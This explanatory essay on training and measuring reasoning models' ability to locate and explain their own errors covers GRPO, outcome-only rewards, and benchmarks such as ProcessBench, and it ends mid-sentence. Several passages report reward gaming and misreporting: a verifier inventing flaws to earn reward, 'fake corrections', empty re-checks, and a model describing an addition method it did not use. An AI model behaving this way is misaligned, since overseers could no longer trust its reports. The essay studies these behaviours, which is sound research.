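# Training reasoning models to identify their actual mistakes

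## What counts as an accurate diagnosis

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In many traces, the model appears to check its work, with phrases like "wait" or "let me re-check that". Some of these passages catch a mistake. Others lead nowhere, or the model starts over and reaches a different answer without saying what was wrong with the old one. One line of research tries to train models to correctly identify the error when their work contains one.

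Reflection is any text in which a model comments on, re-checks or revises its earlier reasoning, whether or not it finds a mistake. Self-diagnosis is narrower, because the model must state what is wrong in its own work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, includes an example of reflection without self-diagnosis. An intermediate version of the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again, but it doesn't point to a faulty line anywhere in the published excerpt.

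### Rewarding the answer

DeepSeek trained that model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. In mathematics, the program is usually an answer checker, which compares the final answer with a known one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, a reward of 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests.

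A reward that depends only on whether the final result is correct is called an outcome-only reward. DeepSeek used nearly this, adding a second reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags but none for the content of the reasoning. The training greatly improved the model's answers, raising its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm underneath was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of G attempts (16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1), and the checker gives each attempt a reward r. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

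Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage climbs to about +3.87 while the other fifteen sit at −0.26. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws attention to this side effect: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When all 16 attempts get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group carries no signal about which attempt was better. (The denominator is zero as well, so *OR Else* (2026) writes the formula with a small positive floor under the standard deviation.)

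Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, while clipping the size of each update and penalizing drift too far from a reference copy of the model. The formula has no term for which line was wrong, so a wrong step in an above-average attempt gets the same positive advantage as the correct steps around it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, but it needs a second model that can judge steps.

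### A remainder that came out wrong

One small mistake is enough to show what a diagnosis has to contain. It comes from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, who present SCoRe, a method that trains a model over two successive attempts at each problem. The problem reads: if n ≡ 2 (mod 7), find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7. (The notation means that n leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 7.)

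In its first attempt, the model correctly writes n as 7k + 2, substitutes, reduces the product to 4·6·8, and multiplies to get 192. It then writes that 192 ≡ 1 (mod 7) and gives 1 as the final answer. But 7 × 27 is 189, so 192 leaves a remainder of 3.

The model then receives a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question" and asking it to correct the error, if any. In its second attempt, the model starts with the same substitution and gets 4·6·8 again. This time it replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying (8 leaves a remainder of 1), gets 4·6·1 = 24, and reduces 24 to 3, which is the right answer. It never mentions 192 again or discusses the first attempt.

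Kumar and colleagues used an algorithm other than GRPO. If they had trained on that first attempt with GRPO, and another attempt in the group had been right, GRPO would have given the correct substitution n = 7k + 2 the same negative advantage as the false reduction.

### Verdict, location, cause

A full diagnosis of the first attempt would have three parts: the verdict that the attempt is wrong, the location of the error (the step that turns 192 into 1), and its cause (an arithmetic slip, since the remainder is 3). Fixing the step is called repair and is separate from diagnosis. The SCoRe example contains a successful repair but no diagnosis.

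Silent repairs like these are common enough that Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) could study them as a class in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They took correct chains of thought from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, altered one number partway through, and had the same model continue from there. They then sorted the recoveries by hand into those where the model's text identified the error and those where it didn't. The two kinds of recovery responded differently to the same changes. When the altered number was off by 101 instead of 1, GPT-4 named the error more often and recovered silently less often. Claude 3 Opus named it slightly less often and made many more silent recoveries. Because these are old models and planted errors, we can't infer much about current systems from the rates. But the different responses are decent evidence that recovering the right answer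 and naming the error are separate abilities, and that improving one need not improve the other.

It is hard to locate a mistake afterwards by comparing the wrong solution with a correct one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that language models struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they have the reference solution. They do markedly better with a corrected version that keeps the student's own approach, because its steps line up with the student's. The second SCoRe attempt does not line up with the first in this way, because it goes through 24 and so has no line to compare with "192 ≡ 1".

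A model can also correctly judge a solution to be wrong but misidentify where the error is. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, gave models worked solutions to grade-school word problems and scored the verdict, the first wrong step and the stated reason separately. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo judged 91.8% of the wrong solutions to be wrong. It identified the first wrong step in 48.8% of the wrong solutions, and both the step and the reason in 46.3%. So it chose the wrong step in nearly half of the solutions it correctly rejected. When it found the right step, it almost always gave the right reason too, though on problems this simple, finding the step may leave little else to explain.

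GPT-4-Turbo was critiquing another model's solutions, not diagnosing its own mistakes. The same experiment shows why verdicts are only informative if the test includes correct solutions. Llama3-8B rejected 98.3% of the wrong solutions, but it accepted only 3.2% of the right ones.

Some of these misses are near misses. The benchmark *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether language models can find a planted step that does not follow from the ones before it. The models often chose a step close to the planted one, but even when answers within two steps counted as correct, their scores for locating the error stayed below their scores for detecting that there was one. A near miss may be good enough for a human reader, who can scan a few lines, but much less useful for a training procedure that penalises one particular step.

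A diagnosis can reach the right verdict but give a false cause, and a carelessly designed reward will reinforce this. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier (a model that grades proofs) by rewarding it for matching human experts' scores. They saw that, on a flawed proof, the verifier could collect the full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the flaws it cited. The SCoRe instruction carries a milder form of this risk. It offers misunderstanding the question as a possible cause of the error, and Kumar and colleagues use the same wording for a quite different problem. A model that repeated this suggestion on the remainder problem would have been right that the first attempt was wrong but given a false cause, because the attempt sets the problem up correctly and then makes a mistake in the division.

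A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a repair. Shao and colleagues report that on hard competition problems, their proof-writing model would recognise that its proof was invalid but run out of room to fix all the errors it had identified. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, measured a related gap between detecting wrong answers and fixing them, using LLaMA-2-7B-chat (a weak model by present standards) on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Retries fixed so few wrong answers that even a perfect detector, with the same limit on retries, would have recovered only an estimated 66 of 1,319 questions.

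We must also decide whether the verdict concerns the answer or the reasoning. An answer checker evaluates only the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but still reached the correct answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it before concluding. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic error that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two traces had a real failure in the argument for the answer. It would be odd to call all 24 either simply wrong or free of error. For training, the sensible target is a verdict on the reasoning, with some rule for errors the model has already withdrawn.

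### Where the error starts and where it shows

Locating a mistake usually means finding the first wrong step. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes two widely used benchmarks, ProcessBench and MR-Ben, that require models to identify this step. Zeng and colleagues told their human annotators to accept a step as long as the correct final answer could still be reached from it.

The remainder problem is about as easy to diagnose as a mistake can be. The false line is the last line of working, it is plainly false, and the wrong answer follows immediately. Most mistakes are harder to diagnose. One of Hegde's examples is a problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. The model writes 16 × 3 = 48, then 48 − 3 = 45, then 45 − 4 = 41, then 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but the answer should be $18. The originating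 error is the decision to multiply in the first line. A reader may well not notice a problem until the third line, which leaves 41 eggs to sell when only 16 were laid. The diagnosis "41 is too many" would identify a symptom of the error but miss the decision to multiply.

In Hegde's data, 67.1% of the failed attempts contained no false equation, so a checker that only redoes the sums would find no errors in them. The proportion could be quite different for a stronger model, but such failures will still occur. The definition of "cause" therefore has to cover wrong plans and misread questions as well as slips.

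Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. A checker ordinarily reads a trace forwards, tests whether the problem and the steps accepted so far support each step, and blames the first step that fails. A bad step can pass this test if it looks plausible at that point, and the checker then blames a later step that depends on it. Wang and colleagues therefore also test whether each step can properly support the next one. They prove that no rule using only the forward-reading evidence can always find the earliest point at which a fault becomes detectable under this two-sided test. (This is close to true by definition, since two traces can look identical to the forward check and differ on the other one.) Even that point may come after the original error, so their method finally compares candidate steps across the whole trace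 to find which best explains the failure.

Tracing an error to its source is laborious in long traces. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a visual tool that marks steps as "polluted" when they inherit an error from an earlier step. In one case study, a user with a 97-step trace had to start from the answer and follow the dependencies backwards to find the step where the error began. When a trace explores and backtracks, it is also unclear which wrong steps should count as errors. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement between the human raters. If careful people disagree about whether an abandoned approach contains an error, labels for the first error will be noisy in the traces where reasoning models do most of their reflecting.

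### Two senses of "what went wrong"

All of this concerns the text. In the remainder problem, anyone who can divide by seven can confirm which statement in the text is false. But "what went wrong?" can also be a question about the computation inside the model that produced the false statement. The model may have written 1 because it computed 7 × 27 as 191, or it may have written a plausible small remainder without dividing. The trace fits both explanations equally well.

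Asking the model would not settle it either. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the one it had used. Anthropic cautions that its technique for examining internal activity captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

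Most work on diagnosis makes claims only about the text of a trace, and the more careful papers are explicit about this. Hegde turns each trace into a small program and tests it, but treats the program as a hypothesis about the procedure the trace describes and makes no claim about the model's internal computation. Yee and colleagues call recoveries "faithful" when the model identifies its error, but their raters saw only the text.

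The main training signals for self-diagnosis also compare the diagnosis with the written work: human labels on steps, a second model's check of a critique, and tests of whether a repair works. They can reward a model for finding the line about 192 and correctly describing its error. An outside grader could earn the same reward by reading the trace carefully, so a rising score on any of these signals is not evidence that the model has gained insight into its own workings.

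## Why rewarding only the final answer can teach the style of reflection

An outcome-only reward never compares a diagnosis with the work it describes. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the remainder problem during GRPO training:

| What the attempt contains | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working, no check | 3 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Correct working, then "let me double-check, yes, that's right", with nothing recalculated | 3 | 1 | +0.58 |
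| The false step 192 ≡ 1, then "I misread the question" and a fresh start that succeeds | 3 | 1 | +0.58 |
| The false step 192 ≡ 1, then "that's wrong, because 7 × 27 is 189", then 192 − 189 = 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

Only the last attempt in the group correctly identifies the line with the mistake and its cause. But the model then makes a subtraction error, so every token of that diagnosis gets −1.73. The empty check and the false claim about misreading the question each get +0.58.

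This is a single unlucky group, and training averages over a great many. To see what happens on average, take the text written so far, s, and a possible next piece of text, c. Leaving some details of GRPO aside, the average push that training gives to c is proportional to

P(right answer | s, c) − P(right answer | s)

Rewarding only the final answer makes a piece of text more likely if writing it raises the model's chance of finishing with the right answer. This follows from a standard derivation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shows that subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the next token.

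Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model has just written 192 ≡ 1 and would recover from there 20% of the time. An empty check leaves the chance at 20%, so on average training neither reinforces nor discourages it. A false diagnosis that happens to trigger a fresh start might raise the chance to 70%, and an accurate one to 80%. Training would then reinforce both diagnoses, and the accurate one only slightly more. The gap should be wider where starting again means redoing a lot of work, as in a long proof with one bad lemma. On short problems, trying again may work nearly as well as knowing what went wrong.

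### Two claims that need different evidence

An outcome-only reward does not distinguish an accurate diagnosis from other text that is equally likely to lead to the right answer. This follows from the definition of the reward. Critics sometimes conflate it with the stronger claim that this matters in practice, which experiments can test. If the stronger claim is true, we should find models whose answers improve with training while their ability to find their own errors does not.

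The stronger claim is that the reward favours empty reflection. One could test this by stopping many attempts at the same point, continuing some with an empty check and others without one, and seeing whether the empty check earns more reward. One could also train the same model under two rewards, one of them outcome-only, then grade the reflections and see whether empty ones multiply only under that reward. The frequency of empty checks in successful attempts isn't enough to support the claim, because if the model was already heading for the right answer, anything it wrote instead would have earned the same positive advantage. A rise in the number of "waits" during training isn't enough either, since some may introduce real checks.

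The original version of GRPO can favour padding in wrong answers because it divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length. For a wrong attempt of 500 tokens with an advantage of −1.73, the penalty is about 0.0035 per token. If the model adds 500 tokens of aimless re-checking and still gets the answer wrong, the penalty falls to about 0.0017 per token. For right answers, the division favours brevity. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original formula and with a version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Under the original formula, responses kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected version curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter.

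This is decent evidence that some of the increase in length that people have taken for deeper thought is an artefact. But Liu and colleagues did not grade the extra text here, so we don't know how much of it was empty checking.

### After the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what reasoning models do after they reach an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these markings. Kang and colleagues counted only the text after the first candidate answer as reflection, which is narrower than the usual sense of the word.

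In over 90% of these reflections, the model kept the answer it already had, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would want.

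The 2% figure is low partly because the first answer was usually right on these benchmarks, which left nothing to correct. A fairer measure is the chance that the next candidate answer is right when the current one is wrong. Kang and colleagues report this for smaller models they trained themselves, and it was also low, between 3.6% and 5.9%.

Those models came from two experiments in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text. In one, Kang and colleagues took successful traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of the data, cutting the traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, with the same number of training tokens. Models trained on six-candidate traces scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on one-candidate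 traces. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for 0.3, although the models wrote over 5,000 more tokens of reflection per problem.

In their other experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether training on more examples of correction makes models better at correcting themselves. For about 6,000 problems, they had both a trace in which the model corrected a wrong answer and a trace in which it only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. The chance of fixing a wrong answer showed no upward trend in either model. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.1% with no corrective traces and 3.6% with only corrective traces.

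Both of those experiments involve imitation, so they bear only indirectly on rewards. Kang and colleagues also compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. This is roughly what the weaker claim would lead us to expect: answers improve and the checking of finished answers barely does. It is not evidence for the stronger claim, which would require empty reflection to have gained from the training. (A similar pattern, behavior collapse, appears when researchers train a model explicitly over two attempts.)

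### The vocabulary of checking

Reflective phrases appear before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition-style mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero, its first model to learn reasoning by reinforcement learning alone. The base model had learned only to continue text, but its answers already contained plenty of self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The model presumably learned this from text people wrote online. Reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a habit the base model already had.

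Liu and colleagues then compared the accuracy of R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection. They used questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight tries, and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This is weaker evidence against reflection than it looks, since a model may reflect when an attempt is going badly. Reflection could then help a lot and still leave those attempts no more accurate than the others.

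The same difficulty appeared in models that take images as well as text. In *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of visual mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and penalizing departures from English. They ran each of the four combinations of model and problem set three times and tracked 15 words and phrases, such as "re-check" and "wait". In one combination, the share of responses containing such words rose during training, while the share of those responses that ended in a correct answer stayed at about 20–30%.

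The 20–30% figure does not measure how many reflections were correct, because nobody graded the reflections. A response counted as reflective if it contained any word from a list that included "yet". The share could also have stayed flat despite some improvement if the model had begun to reflect on harder problems. Ma and colleagues did find that most of the gain in accuracy came from responses with no reflective words. They also found that reflection rose and fell with response length in all four combinations. Their training objective includes the same division by length that Liu and colleagues criticise in GRPO.

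### When the model knows there is an error

Models may be able to correct themselves but fail to notice when they need to. Two studies tested this by telling the model that something was wrong.

In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied traces in which a model works out one solution and then tries others. They inserted prompts pointing to an error made early in the trace and used language models to classify the responses. A "true correction" identified and fixed the error. A "fake correction" changed the wording, but the reasoning that followed still relied on the mistake. When the prompt came during the first solution, Qwen3-8B made a true correction 67.1% of the time and a fake one 32.4% of the time. During later solutions, 64.2% of responses were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals to correct the error, leaving under 5% for true corrections.

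Fake correction is one of the clearest cases in these studies of reflective style without substance. An outcome-only reward would reinforce it, like any other text, whenever the answer was right for some other reason. However, Jiang and colleagues did not compare the model with an earlier version, so their experiment can't show whether training produced the behaviour.

They also counted how often later solutions corrected a wrong first one, across five open models and two benchmarks. Their percentages leave out cases where both solutions were right, but their counts imply that later solutions corrected a wrong first one between 1.1% and 8.2% of the time. In every combination of model and benchmark, right answers turned wrong more often than wrong answers turned right. This is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' finding of a small net gain from continued reflection in all eight of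 their models. I put more weight on the net gain because Kang and colleagues had humans check the step that identifies candidate answers and compared first answers directly with final ones.

Reflection may clear so few errors partly because it often catches later errors rather than the ones that caused them. Jiang and colleagues linked each error to the earlier error that caused it, if there was one. When they corrected only a later error, its cause led to a new error within the next 15 steps in 84.2% of cases. When they corrected the originating error, the resulting tree of errors was less than half as large. A model that says "41 eggs is too many" and adjusts the 41 has done some checking, but it will probably go wrong again if it doesn't correct the mistake that produced the 41.

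*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task with no single correct answer. Eight leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions in which an obvious answer is wrong and a little thought gives the right one. A valid question had to have this structure, be clear and fairly simple, and not copy an existing one. Each model wrote four questions, was told which had failed, explained the failures, wrote itself advice, and tried again.

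The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. But when a second attempt failed, it failed in the same category as before 85.4% of the time. Much of this repetition would happen by chance, because a few kinds of failure, copying above all, were very common. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated the chance level at 74.7%, so the excess is real but only about 11 points. Language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately with human graders.

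Just asking the model to replace the failed items worked about as well as first having it write keywords or step-by-step instructions for itself. Written explanations of the failure did better overall by roughly one item, but the difference was not statistically reliable within six of the eight models. On this task, then, much of the benefit of "reflection" came from getting a second try. If the same holds during training, rewarding only the final answer probably does little to make the explanations more accurate.

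That study involved no training, and its models are now well behind the frontier. The other four studies used open models. Kang, Liu, Ma and their colleagues trained models of 8 billion parameters or fewer in their own experiments. Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, the larger of which had 32 billion parameters. A stronger model may benefit more from an accurate diagnosis because it is better at making the repair. If so, the same reward would encourage accuracy more strongly.

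### What outcome training can improve

The average-push formula gives some reason for optimism about outcome-only rewards. A check that actually turns wrong answers into right ones raises the chance of reward, so training should make such checks more common. The main doubt is how often checks correct wrong answers, and the evidence above probably understates how often they do.

Kang and colleagues counted reflection only from the first candidate answer onward. If a model writes 192 ≡ 1, notices the slip on the next line and then answers 3, the repair counts towards first-try accuracy. Some of the 7.7-point improvement in first answers after reinforcement learning might therefore come from better checking before the first answer. Jiang and colleagues' results give this reading some support. In their traces, reflection was more frequent and more thorough in the first solution than in later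 ones, and most true corrections also occurred there. Measuring how much of the gain comes from these checks would require grading them in first solutions before and after training.

Late checks also have some value. Kang and colleagues tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector model found a candidate answer. This cut token use by 29.9%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting the model continue therefore removed about a fifth of its errors, though this could be an overestimate because the detector may sometimes have stopped a trace too early. Accuracy fell most, by 5.8 points, on AIME 2025, the benchmark on which the model scored lowest.

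A check that confirms a right answer can also be good, since checking involves accepting correct work as well as rejecting mistakes. Kang and colleagues put right answers that stay right and wrong answers that stay the same into one "confirmatory" class, though the model judged correctly in the first case and missed an error in the second. Recalculating 192 ÷ 7 and getting the same remainder is worthwhile in a way that writing "yes, that's right" is not, but a count of changed answers would treat the two alike.

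The best-known evidence that outcome training can build on real checking comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama. Before training, Qwen was already more likely to verify its results and abandon failing approaches, among other habits. When Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen. Ma and colleagues cite this work as one reason for choosing Qwen models for their own experiments.

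Surprisingly, the examples worked about as well when their solutions were wrong, as long as they displayed the habits. The examples may have given Llama a habit of trying checks, and the reward then strengthened the checks that helped. I think this is more likely than the explanation that only the style matters. Countdown is well suited to this kind of learning because a player can test a proposed solution with one line of arithmetic, and a failed test is a clear reason to try another combination. The game also requires very little diagnosis. The model needs to know that 47 is not the target, but it can win without working out which of its earlier choices was the mistake.

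## Measuring whether a model names the right error

A test of diagnosis needs worked solutions where the location of the first error is already known. Researchers either have people label mistakes that models made (natural errors) or add a mistake to a correct solution (inserted errors).

### Natural and inserted errors

Inserting an error into a solution takes little effort, and the tester knows the error's location and cause. The tester also keeps the original solution, and can use both versions to check whether a model catches the error and whether it reports one when there is none. PRMBench, a mathematics benchmark, uses inserted errors. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models wrote PRMBench's faulty steps to fit predefined error types, and people then checked that each fault was of the intended type.

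Such a test contains only the kinds of error its designers thought of. The edit can also be easy to spot. If someone changes 24 to 25 in the successful answer to the remainder problem but leaves the last line alone, the last line no longer follows from the work above it, as it would if a model had carried its own mistake forward. A bad plan, such as multiplying the ducks' eggs by three, leaves no such mismatch.

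Natural errors are realistic but hard for people to label. For ProcessBench, which uses natural errors in mathematics, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise and gave them reference solutions. They kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed on the first wrong step, and they discarded about 30%. Among the flawed solutions they kept from the hardest problem set, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8%. A benchmark built this way omits many of the mistakes that are hardest to locate. It also becomes outdated, because newer models may make different mistakes.

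Tests that use natural errors and tests that use inserted ones can rank models differently. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter process reward model (a model that scores individual reasoning steps) trained partly on solutions with inserted errors. It scores higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on PRMBench, which uses inserted errors (73.9 to 68.8), but lower on ProcessBench, which uses natural ones (74.3 to 87.9). Training on inserted errors may explain some of this, though the benchmarks also differ in what they count as a fault. Evaluations should probably take their main score from natural errors and use inserted ones for controlled questions, such as whether a model misses the same error more often when it comes late in a trace.

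### What ProcessBench measures

One ProcessBench problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. It comes with a solution by a small Qwen model, split into steps numbered from zero. Step 0 states that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Step 2 states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two have opposite signs. This error leads toward 28, but the correct answer is 152. The item is therefore labeled 2. A model under test reads the problem and the steps and must return that label, or −1 for a solution with no errors.

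There are 3,400 items, drawn from four problem sets that run from grade-school to olympiad level. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the model names exactly the labelled step, and b the share of correct solutions it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that accepts everything has a = 0 and so scores zero. These are some published results, with the olympiad-level OlympiadBench part shown in detail:

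| Model under test | Year of result | First error located | Correct work accepted | F1 on this part | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2024 | 35.1% | 69.9% | 46.7 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 45.8% | 58.4% | 51.4 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 2025 | 68.2% | 75.8% | 71.8 | 74.3 |
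| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 70.8% | 77.4% | 73.9 | 75.8 |

The two Llama models have the same F1 on this part, but one rejects 5.9% of correct solutions and the other rejects 30.1%. The 2025 and 2026 scores are lower than o1-mini's because they come from small models built to score steps. They show how well a grader can do with fairly little compute and don't measure the strongest current models.

From the labels, Zheng and colleagues also found that 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for the hardest set.

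Models that detect errors well in mathematics do not necessarily do so in other subjects. Sun and colleagues tested 22 models on a similar benchmark of 3,595 solutions in science and logic and found them markedly worse at detecting errors there than in mathematics. General language models tended to report too many errors, while process reward models tended to overlook them. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which concerns models that use tools, found a different tendency, with the strongest models too readily labelling steps as correct. The balance between missed errors and false alarms evidently has to be measured separately for each kind of work.

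### Finding errors and fixing them

The best-known early result comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 traces from Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, only 52.87% of the time. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly with each other on the tasks they labelled.

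Tyen and colleagues then cut PaLM 2's trace just before the mistake, had it write a different step, and let it finish. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, while cutting at a random step corrected 5% to 22%. Knowing the location clearly helped, but the title's claim that models "can correct them" is generous, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task.

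Reasoning models have since changed the first half of that conclusion. By the end of 2024, o1-mini could locate the first error in most flawed olympiad solutions, which are much harder than word sorting but average only about nine steps. Errors in longer, messier work are still hard to locate. On a benchmark of agents' failed attempts at tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 found the earliest wrong step 28% of the time when prompted directly, while their own 14-billion-parameter model found it 54% of the time.

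On hard problems, fixing errors may now be a larger obstacle than detecting them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 critiques. This raised the accuracy of its verdicts on AIME 2025 competition answers from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model used these critiques to revise its answers, its accuracy was 15.0%, compared with 14.4% without critiques. Tang and colleagues found that the critiques often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, or pointed to an error but gave only vague advice.

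The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks. Only 14.4% of the model's answers were right, so if the test kept that mix, a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored about 86%.

### A score for each part

The remedy is to score the parts of a diagnosis separately and to include plenty of correct work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model examines 100 flawed traces and 100 correct ones:

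| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: detection rate | Flawed traces rejected / all flawed traces | 80/100 = 80% |
| Verdict: false-alarm rate | Correct traces rejected / all correct traces | 10/100 = 10% |
| Location accuracy | Right step named / flawed traces rejected | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Cause accuracy | Right cause given / right steps named | 40/50 = 80% |

This model gives a fully correct diagnosis for 40 of the 100 flawed traces. Its F1 by the ProcessBench formula would be 64, but a reader can't tell from that score whether the model misses errors, places them at the wrong step or reports errors that don't exist.

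False alarms matter more as a model improves, because more of its work is correct. For example, if a model rejects 80% of flawed traces and 10% of correct ones, and only 100 of 1,000 traces are flawed, it will reject 80 flawed traces and 90 correct ones, so most of its rejections will be wrong.

Cause is the hardest part to score, and many evaluations leave it out. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses one benchmark whose full version requires an explanation and a correction, but the paper evaluates only the step. Sun and colleagues' annotators recorded a type of error (knowledge, factual, computational, logical or other) and a specific reason. A program can easily check the type, but 93.9% of the errors in their analogical reasoning problems are logical, so a model could score well there by answering "logical error" every time. It is better to have a person or a second model compare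 the stated cause with the annotator's written reason, and to check a sample of the second model's judgements by hand.

### Traces with several errors

ProcessBench labels only the first error in a solution because it is debatable whether later steps count as errors. If a solution gives x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still produce wrong results. Labeling only the first error is reasonable for short solutions. In a long trace, however, the first error may be in an approach the model tried and dropped, and later mistakes may be unrelated to it.

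A workable rule is to mark a step as an error only if it is wrong even when all earlier steps are accepted. In the duck problem, this rule marks 16 × 3 = 48 but not the correct subtractions that follow. Annotators then set aside any error that the model withdraws later in the trace. The model is scored on whether it locates the earliest remaining error and, separately, on how many of the others it finds. If no errors remain, the trace counts as correct. The withdrawn errors are still useful, since the model may have written a diagnosis when it withdrew them.

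The rule requires reading the whole trace before judging any step. Zhang and colleagues found that a step-scoring model marked the wrong step as the error in 37.6% of cases when it wasn't shown the later steps. Including those steps reduced the rate to 15.7%, largely because the model stopped treating useful detours as errors.

### Correcting one step and resuming

Step labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. A counterfactual test offers a check that needs only the right final answer and a corrected version of the step. The comparison with a random step in the work of Tyen and colleagues is an early version of the idea. A fuller version goes like this:

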